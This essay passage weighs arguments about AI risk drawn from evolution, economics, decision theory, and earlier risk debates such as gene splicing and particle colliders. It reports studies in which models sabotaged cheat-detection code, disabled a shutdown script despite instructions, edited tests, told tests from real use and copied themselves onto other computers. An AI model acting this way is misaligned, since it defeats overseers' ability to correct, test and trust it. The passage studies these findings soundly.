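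Pope uses the same point against the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when AI abilities leap ahead in many areas at once and safety methods stop working. Humans made such a leap when culture let them keep what earlier generations had learned. Even if only a ten-thousandth of that learning survived, Pope calculates, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no comparable reserve to release, because they already spend most of their computing power on training one large model. (A biologist would add that songbirds and chimpanzees also pass on learned behaviour, but humans pass on far more, so Pope's argument needs only a small repair.)

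In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, asks readers to imagine that humans had consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, and that civilization had developed gradually over millions of years. He argues that everyone would then have worried less about AI, so what actually happened must be some evidence for worry. He also finds little comfort in Pope's explanation, because if a mind's values depend on the details of its training data, developers who keep changing the data and the methods should expect surprises.

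Mowshowitz is right that an imperfect parallel can still provide some evidence. But he does not say how much, and Pope has identified the kind of difference that Hesse called essential. Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but it is very weak evidence about how often this will happen in AI training or how far the goals will diverge. Hubinger and colleagues claimed no more than this. In a footnote, they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they don't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny.

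Direct evidence now supports most of what people once argued by analogy with evolution. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, which is the red-door problem in a real system.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave one of Anthropic's models documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. Asked to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training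 that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

Nobody could have predicted that remedy from the history of primates. The experiment shows that training can produce unintended behaviour that spreads well beyond the training tasks, and readers can be confident of that without appealing to evolution. It does not show how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where those cheats would work.

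The fourth row of the table has also become less reassuring. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers still have far more control than evolution did, but a test is less informative when the system recognizes it.

### Evolution and the drive to dominate

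The other camp uses evolution too. In their Scientific American article, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, use examples from animals to support the argument they share with Pinker. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Both sexes are intelligent, so intelligence cannot explain the fighting. Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone explains it better.

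The main claim is standard biology. A drive to dominate evolves where dominance helps animals reproduce, and intelligence alone does not create that drive. The hormonal explanation is too simple, though, because female spotted hyenas usually outrank males.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, for example, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off many animals more intelligent than plants. They say that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and that AI does none of these today. They add that AI depends on people for electricity and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive.

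They acknowledge that the last argument is temporary, since a superintelligence might no longer need us if machines ran the mines, power stations and chip factories. They also write that cooperation between species is "very likely to emerge" from natural selection. That is a claim about evolutionary biology, and the four researchers work in computing, mathematics and neuroscience. Specialists study many cases of cooperation between species, but at least as many cases of parasitism.

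The main reply to both articles is instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give a system reason to seek power and survival. This argument doesn't rely on biology. LeCun's article led to a public debate about it in 2019, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone might switch it off on the way, its best plan includes disabling the switch. The robot needs no hatred and, in Russell's words as reproduced by Parlons Futur, "no built-in survival instinct". He called this a simple mathematical observation.

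LeCun answered that anyone clever enough to build such a machine would know not to give it that goal without safeguards. He was disputing how people would design the robot, while Russell was describing what follows from a given design. Alexander Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking came up earlier, writes in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* (signed TurnTrout) that both sides missed the real question, which is how probable it is, given what we believe about the system's goals, that seeking power is the best plan or that training teaches it.

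Russell's conclusion follows if four things are true of the robot:

- It plans towards a goal and can foresee that someone may switch it off.
- Being off would stop it from reaching the goal.
- It can prevent this at little cost.
- Nothing else in its goals counts against doing so.

LeCun rejects the last condition, and Thorstad's remark about not robbing banks is an objection of the same type. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, rejects the first. His essay *What Does AI Want?* argues that we use the word "goal" for two different things: an animal's lasting drives, which are tied to its own survival, and an AI system's narrow targets, which depend on the context. He adds that an AI system sits idle until someone gives it a task. A reader replied that AI was just a chatbot until about a year ago, that agents now pursue goals for around an hour, and that this period doubles roughly every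 seven months. The objection is fair, because a longer task gives a system more time in which being switched off would matter, though it does not by itself give the system lasting drives.

Experimenters have since built something close to Russell's robot. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of easy problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the script, even when instructed not to interfere. In one set-up, a model did so in 97% of runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of the experiment and found that the models stopped resisting when clearly instructed that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems.

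This gives both sides some support. The models probably interfered to finish the task, which is the mechanism Russell described. A clear rule often stopped them, which is the kind of safeguard LeCun had in mind. But the stakes were trivial, and the models had little to gain by hiding their intentions.

Readers can therefore be highly confident that intelligence alone brings no urge to dominate. This gives them very little reason to conclude that AI will not seek power, because Russell's argument does not depend on evolution. Instrumental convergence is a good reason to test for power-seeking, and present systems sometimes show a weak form of it. How strongly more capable systems will seek power depends on the goals that training gives them, and the argument takes those goals as given.

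### What biologists say

Most people in these disputes argue from evolution without being evolutionary biologists, so we should also consult specialists. Viktor Müller studies virus evolution, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote a standard work on the major transitions in the history of life. In *Evolvable AI*, they and the AI researcher Luc Steels consider AI systems that could themselves evolve. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems get copied, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems copy themselves in an open environment and nobody is in control. They draw on decades of experiments with evolving computer programs, in which selfish copying reliably led to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

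This undercuts part of the argument in Scientific American. AI "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection" because of how developers have built it so far, but natural selection works on anything that copies itself with inherited variation. This also counts against the claim by Richards and colleagues that selection tends towards cooperation between species.

Boudry accepts the danger of the ecosystem scenario but thinks it is a long way off. In *The Selfish Machine?*, he and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already answered a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition would select for selfish AI. They reply that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more an intelligent agent directs it, and that companies choosing which models to develop can select for obedience, as dog breeders do. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026)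 restates the point as a contrast between domestic and feral animals.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong too. Developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so a rare but catastrophic fault may escape their tests. Boudry grants this but says that breeders worked the same way for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics, and still got docile dogs.

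He is right about dogs, and breeding is a closer parallel to AI training than wild evolution is. It gives some reason for optimism about present systems. But a breeder could see a dog in nearly all the situations it would ever face, and the worst mistake was a dog that bit someone. An AI system may later get opportunities that no test can convincingly offer it, such as control of its own servers, and the parallel weakens as systems gain such options.

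The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry says that in biology, a deceiver spreads false information to help itself survive or reproduce. A deployed language model has no such stake, so he concludes that models only appear to deceive. Biologists can use the word that way, but someone whose AI system conceals a change to a program has the same problem however deception is defined, and training can reward concealment whether or not the model reproduces.

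Müller and colleagues cite two papers as evidence of how close the danger is. A 2025 paper reports that AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and a 2026 paper reports that models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues concede that evolution did not produce these abilities. The experiments show that some systems can copy themselves, as the ecosystem scenario requires, but not that the copies would survive in the wild for long enough, with enough variation, to evolve.

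Müller and colleagues also appeal to authority when they say they find it alarming that their own "intuition" agrees with that of Hendrycks, a leading expert on AI safety. Szathmáry's standing is an excellent reason to believe him about what selfish copying leads to, but a much weaker reason to believe him about when AI systems will begin to copy themselves freely, which depends on computer security and on what companies do. Müller and colleagues' argument that regulators should act before the evidence is complete is about policy, as is Boudry's answer that excessive caution about nuclear power and genetically modified crops caused many deaths.

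According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, two other biologists, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, think humans and AI might one day form a single evolutionary unit, as two microbes did when they merged to form the ancestor of complex cells. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would rather drop such comparisons, and argues in *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025) that people have a different kind of responsibility for systems they engineer than for anything that evolves.

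Evolutionary biologists agree that uncontrolled copying with variation is dangerous, and readers can be highly confident in that general principle. But biologists have not agreed on which biological process AI most resembles, so their field does not support a prediction of either disaster or safety.

### Principals and agents

Economists have an extensive theory about people who act for others. In this theory, a principal, such as a shop owner, hires an agent, such as a salesperson, whose interests differ from the owner's and whose work the owner cannot fully observe. Several writers on AI treat humans as the principal and an AI system as the agent.

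A small example shows how the theory works. Suppose a sale succeeds with 80% probability if the salesperson works hard and 50% if not, and hard work costs the salesperson the equivalent of $30. The owner sees only whether the sale succeeds, so pays a bonus *b* for success. The salesperson will work hard if

0.8*b* − 30 ≥ 0.5*b*,

which means the bonus must be at least $100. The expected payment is then $80, and the salesperson comes out $50 ahead after the cost of the effort. If the owner could watch, $30 would be enough. Assuming that the salesperson could earn nothing elsewhere, economists call the extra $50 an agency rent. The owner loses some money to it but does not lose the shop.

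The economist Robin Hanson used this theory against the worried side in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He was replying to Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which describes AI systems that learn to seek influence and behave well only while they depend on people. Hanson read this as a claim that agency problems become catastrophic when agents are much smarter than their principals. He wrote that economists had studied agency problems for decades and had found no such pattern. People hire lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do, and usually lose only modest amounts as a result.

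In *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether the literature supported either side. They concluded that it does not conflict with Christiano's story but is of little help in assessing it. Economists have rarely modelled a principal who is much less capable than the agent. A small change in a model's assumptions can also reverse its result, so nobody can safely extend the models to a new case. The models usually assume that someone will enforce the contract and that the agent works for pay. The agency rent measures what the agent gains, which may be far less than the harm to everyone else.

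The example above shows why these assumptions matter. The owner can calculate the $100 bonus only if they know everything the salesperson might do. If the salesperson can fake a sale in a way the owner has never thought of, the bonus rewards fake sales. If the salesperson can take the till and no court will act, the size of the bonus hardly matters. Lawyers and doctors also answer to courts and licensing bodies and risk a bad reputation, and the people who judge them are about as capable as they are.

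Hanson was right that economists have not found that smarter agents cause disasters. But they have seldom studied such agents, so his argument gives little reassurance. It does put some burden on those who say that a large gap in ability turns ordinary agency losses into catastrophe. They could write down a model and show which assumptions produce that result.

Rewarding a result you can observe may encourage something you did not want. Economists established this for people, and the lesson carries over to AI, as Claude Code showed directly when it edited tests. But the theory gives almost no guidance on how large or small the eventual losses will be.

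### Coherence theorems

An argument from decision theory looks more rigorous because it involves theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have argued that a capable agent must act as if it maximized expected utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility gives every outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability and picks the option with the highest total. They argue that any other agent will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. They expect capable systems to avoid such mistakes and so come to pursue some quantity single-mindedly, which could be dangerous.

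The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. A trader can charge them a penny for each swap to a fruit they prefer. After three swaps, they have the original fruit and three fewer pennies.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite proves what the argument requires. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility. It does not show that an agent who violates the axioms will make self-defeating choices, which takes a separate argument, such as the money pump.

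Thornley concentrates on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. A traveller might be unable to rank a holiday in Rome against one in Tokyo, even after $100 is added to the Rome trip. An indifferent person would then choose Rome, so this traveller neither prefers one of the trips nor is indifferent between them.

This traveller seems open to a trick. Holding a ticket to Rome plus $100, they might swap both for a ticket to Tokyo, then swap that for a ticket to Rome without the $100. Neither swap goes against their preferences, yet they end up $100 worse off. Thornley proposes that the traveller never choose an option worse than one already turned down. Having given up Rome plus $100, the traveller then refuses plain Rome and goes to Tokyo, so the trick fails even though their preferences are still incomplete.

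Decision theorists have long doubted that rationality requires the completeness axiom, and the mathematician Robert Aumann published a theory of utility without it in 1962. The confident version of the argument about AI borrowed this requirement from decision theory and treated it as settled.

Some defenders replied that Thornley was disputing the word "theorem", and that the money pumps still show which way pressure pushes an agent. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied more substantially in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They compare an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a change. Often, all the members could gain by agreeing in advance to accept some losses in return for concessions from the others, and an agent that made enough of these bargains would end up with complete preferences. Sami Petersen defended Thornley's side in *Invulnerable Incomplete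 Preferences* (2023) by proving formally that agents following a rule like the traveller's can avoid self-defeating choices without coming to behave as if their preferences were complete.

Thornley is right about the theorems. Wentworth and Lorell identify a possible pressure towards completeness, but it affects only agents that can make such bargains with themselves and have reason to, and nobody has shown that training produces such agents. Even a proof that AI systems must maximize expected utility would not show that they are dangerous. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018) that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that assigns the highest value to twitching.

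Researchers can also measure how consistent AI models' preferences are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models chose more consistently and came closer to fitting a single utility function. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's expectation. But the researchers required a choice from each pair, with no option to leave the pair unranked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that larger models avoid cycles like the one with the fruit, but much weaker evidence about completeness, the axiom that Thornley disputes.

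The theorems are certain, and we can be fairly confident that a system open to obvious money pumps would lose out to one that was not. But the claim that advanced AI will single-mindedly maximize something also depends on premises about training, and anyone who cites the theorems to support it should state those premises.

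## How earlier risk fields got their experts

Since 1945, governments and scientists have had to judge the risks of nuclear war, gene splicing, particle colliders and self-replicating machines without having seen the disasters they feared. In the dispute over each risk, people who knew part of the subject claimed authority over more of it.

### Nuclear war

Generals claimed authority over nuclear war because they had commanded bombers and armies in the Second World War. Their rivals were analysts at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation funded by the US Air Force. RAND grew out of wartime operational research, in which, according to American Heritage, "mixed teams" of physicists, zoologists, economists and others studied recent military operations to predict the next ones. Those teams soon learned whether their predictions were right, but RAND's analysts had no such check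 because they were studying a kind of war that nobody had fought.

Alain Enthoven was an economist who moved from RAND to the Pentagon in 1961, according to American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*. In a well-known story, a general questioned his judgement, and Enthoven replied that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. The reply rebutted any claim that the general had direct experience of nuclear war, but it didn't make Enthoven an expert. The general also had relevant referred expertise, since he knew how crews behave under fire and how often equipment fails.

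The analysts tried to replace the missing experience with simulation. Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi tells this history in her book on Herman Kahn, RAND's most famous strategist, which includes the chapter *Faith and Insight in War-Gaming*. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) compares the rival versions of a "Cold War Game" that two RAND divisions built in the mid-1950s. The mathematicians reduced political choices to numbers, and their game escalated to nuclear war several times. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union began by dropping hydrogen bombs, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied both. The social scientists had people act out a realistic crisis, and no player ever used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison wrote afterwards that players who had called for bold policies in print usually became as cautious as the leaders they had criticized.

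*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* credits this restraint to realism, which made players feel responsible for their actions. That is plausible, but the rules also differed, so the comparison can't establish that realism was the cause. It does show how much a simulation depends on its designers. The social scientists complained that the mathematicians had hidden judgement in their game's variables rather than eliminating it. The mathematicians never found a good way to express human behaviour in numbers, and their version failed. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the State Department adopted the social scientists' model, but its popularity is not evidence that real leaders would behave like the players.

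One later series of games could be compared with real events. In the Pentagon's Sigma games of the 1960s, senior officials played out a war in Vietnam, and the Hoover Institution calls the results a "chillingly accurate forecast" of how the war might go. This is some evidence that gaming works, but the players could draw on recent experience of conventional war in Asia, while nobody had similar experience of a nuclear exchange.

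The civilians' conclusions were better supported when they could count something. Enthoven told WGBH that American strategy in the 1950s assumed overwhelming Soviet superiority on land. His office re-examined the figures and found that many Soviet divisions were small or badly undermanned. It is much harder to tell whether RAND gave good advice about preventing nuclear war, because the absence of such a war could be due to luck.

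It is also hard to know what the analysts believed. In 1958 Albert Wohlstetter of RAND warned publicly of a "delicate balance of terror". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* quotes the historian Ron Robin, who concludes that Wohlstetter never really thought a Soviet nuclear attack was probable. A reader who took the warning as an expert's estimate of the odds would have been misled.

### Gene splicing

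In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Within two years, researchers had an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would splice in DNA from animal viruses.

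According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Berg chose about 150 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, for a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They were the leading experts on making the new organisms, but few knew much about how bacteria cause epidemics, and many had received only "rudimentary instruction" in handling dangerous microbes. On the second day, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked members of a panel on the risks to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics. The panelists sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little.

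Anderson was one of the few people there with such experience. He and a colleague presented evidence that K12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass new genes to other gut bacteria. The panel had also considered how harmless K12 might be, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to think about it properly. In a letter whose signatories included molecular biologists, the campaign group Science for the People warned the meeting that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

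On the last morning the scientists voted to resume most experiments with safeguards, such as secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Only four or five voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

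In February 1977 The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* complained that the debate over recombinant DNA had "grossly underrepresented" epidemiology and evolution. Its author had left medical microbiology years earlier and hoped that people with better credentials would take up the subject. That June, specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease met at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive the stomach, settle in the intestine among competitors, harm its host and spread to other people. The specialists knew that *E. coli* K12 did several of these things very poorly, and they agreed that inserting a piece of foreign DNA would not make it cause epidemics. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the proceedings as *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*.

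Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested a version of Pollack's original fear. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K12 and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. By then, researchers had also carried out more than 250 investigations with spliced DNA and seen no harm. That record was weaker evidence than the mouse experiment, because even if each investigation had a one in 200 chance of causing harm, there would have been more than a one in four chance of seeing none in 250.

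The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. Fredrickson, then its director, argues that it would be unfair to judge the Asilomar meeting by the fact that none of the feared hazards had appeared by the time he wrote. He is right, because the participants could not have known this, and a pause was reasonable given what they did know. But some of the knowledge they lacked already existed in 1975, and Berg could have invited more of the people who had it.

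### Particle colliders and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

At Asilomar, people from one field worried about a danger that specialists from another later dismissed. Critics of particle colliders, by contrast, worried that specialists were too confident in their own field. Physicists built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva to smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that converted everything it touched into more of itself.

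The physicists who wrote the safety reviews relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. These particles have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon and many stars should have disappeared. An influential 1999 analysis put the chance that RHIC would produce dangerous strange matter below two in a billion per year.

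Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, accept that this is a serious argument but deny that its result is the probability of disaster. It is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the figure in the safety report. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if it does.

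Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. This example is from Ord and colleagues. The table adds three invented examples with larger risks.

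| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 1.08% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 3% |

The correction matters most when the reported risk is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so a one in a thousand chance of error would barely change them. But arguments about advanced AI are much more likely than that to be flawed. As the last two rows show, correcting for this can raise a low estimate or lower a high one. The corrected estimate always lies between the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is not.

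Ord and colleagues offer some evidence about how often scientific arguments fail. One statistical study estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The error can be in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular case or in the calculation:

- Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay helps to keep it warm.
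- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7.
- NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The 1999 analysis for RHIC needed about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3%, far greater than two in a billion.

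In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. A philosopher had helped find the flaw, but the corrected upper limit on the risk was lower than the one from 1999.

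The LHC review of black holes was better built because it used three arguments, each needed only if the ones before it failed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any tiny black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that such black holes are harmless. If both claims were wrong, such black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one in a hundred chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. They are not fully independent, since the same two people wrote them, but three arguments are still much safer than one.

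Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Nobody can be that sure that an argument is correct, so the figure can only be a probability that assumes the physics is right.

The weak point in the reply by Ord and colleagues is P(X|not A), the probability of a disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They admit that nobody knows what value to give it, and most flaws in a safety report would not make a disaster likely, as the repaired gap in the RHIC argument shows. For illustration, they suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be bold to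 assume this without an argument, but a physicist could reasonably reply that the collisions would probably be harmless even if nobody had written a safety report.

They also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. They argue that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. For the LHC, they wanted a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics to estimate the chance of a flaw and decide what risk was acceptable. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, did have outside scientists check its safety report, but those scientists were also physicists.

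Both colliders ran for years without destroying anything. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would have survived a disaster to record it. The evidence from distant stars is better in this respect, because we would still be here if black holes had destroyed them.

### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines far smaller than a cell that could build almost anything by positioning molecules. He warned that assemblers able to copy themselves might spread out of control, a danger that became known as "grey goo". Drexler was then a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and in 1991 MIT awarded him a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology, a field he had largely invented. His main critic, Richard Smalley, had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for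 helping to discover a new form of carbon. Smalley also campaigned for public funding of nanotechnology and feared that talk of its dangers would put people off the field.

Drexler and Smalley argued about molecular assemblers in four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley had previously objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers and, like an enzyme, would guide whole molecules into place. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals, so an assembler based on them could build little more than "the meat and bone of biology".

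Drexler said his machines would work like a factory, with computers and conveyors bringing molecules together in the right positions, and would use no enzymes. He referred Smalley to his technical book. Smalley told him, "You are still in a pretend world". Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

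Each man had some of the relevant expertise. Smalley knew from practice how rarely molecules react as a chemist intends, while Drexler had spent years on the engineering of the whole system. But neither could point to a working example or a decisive experiment. Smalley overstated his case about water. Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with only traces of water. He also wrongly treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work.

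Drexler wrote in June 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim about water, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Drexler co-founded the institute, and the scientists' silence is weak evidence, but he was right on this point. The same month, he published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines, as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported. Someone could therefore believe his factories would work without expecting grey goo, although he still thought runaway replicators were physically possible. He later told Open Philanthropy that his proposal did not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

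In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and said the possible toxicity of loose nanoparticles deserved more attention. In 2005 a committee of the US National Research Council held a workshop of experts on whether factories like those Drexler proposed could work. Its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), concluded that his calculations used accepted science but that nobody could reliably predict such a factory's speed, error rate or efficiency. The committee compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. It recommended funding researchers who could run experiments.

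The Americans' verdict was more useful because they said what was missing and how to find it. A lack of evidence in journals means little when hardly anyone has done the experiments.

Researchers have now done some of those experiments. In 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a company owned by a Canadian banknote printer, reported removing single hydrogen, carbon and silicon atoms and adding pairs of carbon atoms by mechanical positioning, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the website of one of its scientists. The work used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move a probe by less than the width of an atom. The paper dates from late May, according to *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a newsletter on molecular nanotechnology. According to an earlier issue, it has about 47 authors, including Robert Freitas, a long-time supporter of Drexler's ideas.

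*Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on a cryonics website, argues that Drexler never denied that a factory would need many reactions, special tools and error correction, and that his disagreement with Smalley was more basic. The letters suggest that they disagreed about whether mechanical positioning can control a reaction. The experiments show that it can in at least a few cases, without water or enzymes, which is a success for Drexler. But they don't show that there are as many reliable reactions as a factory would need, and a machine that copies itself is even further away. So forty years after *Engines of Creation*, chemists can judge parts of the proposal from experience, but nobody is an expert on grey goo the way the scientists at Falmouth were experts on gut bacteria.

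### What turned claimants into experts

People in these disputes became better judges of the danger mainly by running experiments on parts of the problem, bringing in fields that had been missing, or having outsiders review their work. The table compares how far each group got.

| Danger | Experiments on parts | Missing fields | Outside review | Have events settled the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
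| Nuclear war | Weapons tests and troop counts, but nothing close to a real exchange | Social scientists took part, but the mathematical approach dominated | Limited, because much of the work was secret | No |
| Gene splicing | Yes, on the survival of K12 and on infection in mice | Specialists in infection joined in 1977 | Public hearings and an NIH committee | Largely |
| Colliders | Cosmic rays served as a natural experiment | A philosopher helped to find one flaw | Yes, though mostly by other physicists | Partly |
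| Nanotechnology | Very few before 2026 | Chemists joined as critics, not as partners | Yes, in 2004 and 2006 | No |

Experiments probably made the most difference. More letters between Drexler and Smalley would not have settled which reactions would work, while Rowe and Martin answered a narrower question by experimenting on mice. RAND's war games were a poor substitute for experiments because a game's designers largely decide what can happen in it, whereas the mouse experiments could have produced results that nobody expected.

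Adding experts from another field helped when they knew something that could change the answer, such as what a bacterium needs to cause an epidemic. Review helped most when the reviewers had skills the authors lacked or, like the American committee, said which experiments would settle the matter. By these standards, the studies in which AI models edit their own tests or disable a shutdown script are experiments on parts of the problem, more like the work on K12 than a war game. But the mice were much closer to the feared event than current models are to a superintelligence.

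Four cases cannot support a strong general rule, especially when people choose them after learning how they ended. *The Asilomar Conference*, for example, is a case study written partly to find lessons for AI, and writers with that aim tend to pick events that seem to offer some. Gene splicing may also have been an unusually easy problem, because the specialists already existed and researchers could test the danger in a secure laboratory without risking an epidemic. Experts may have become reliable there because the danger was easy to test, and copying the format of the Falmouth workshop would then do little for a problem that is harder to test.

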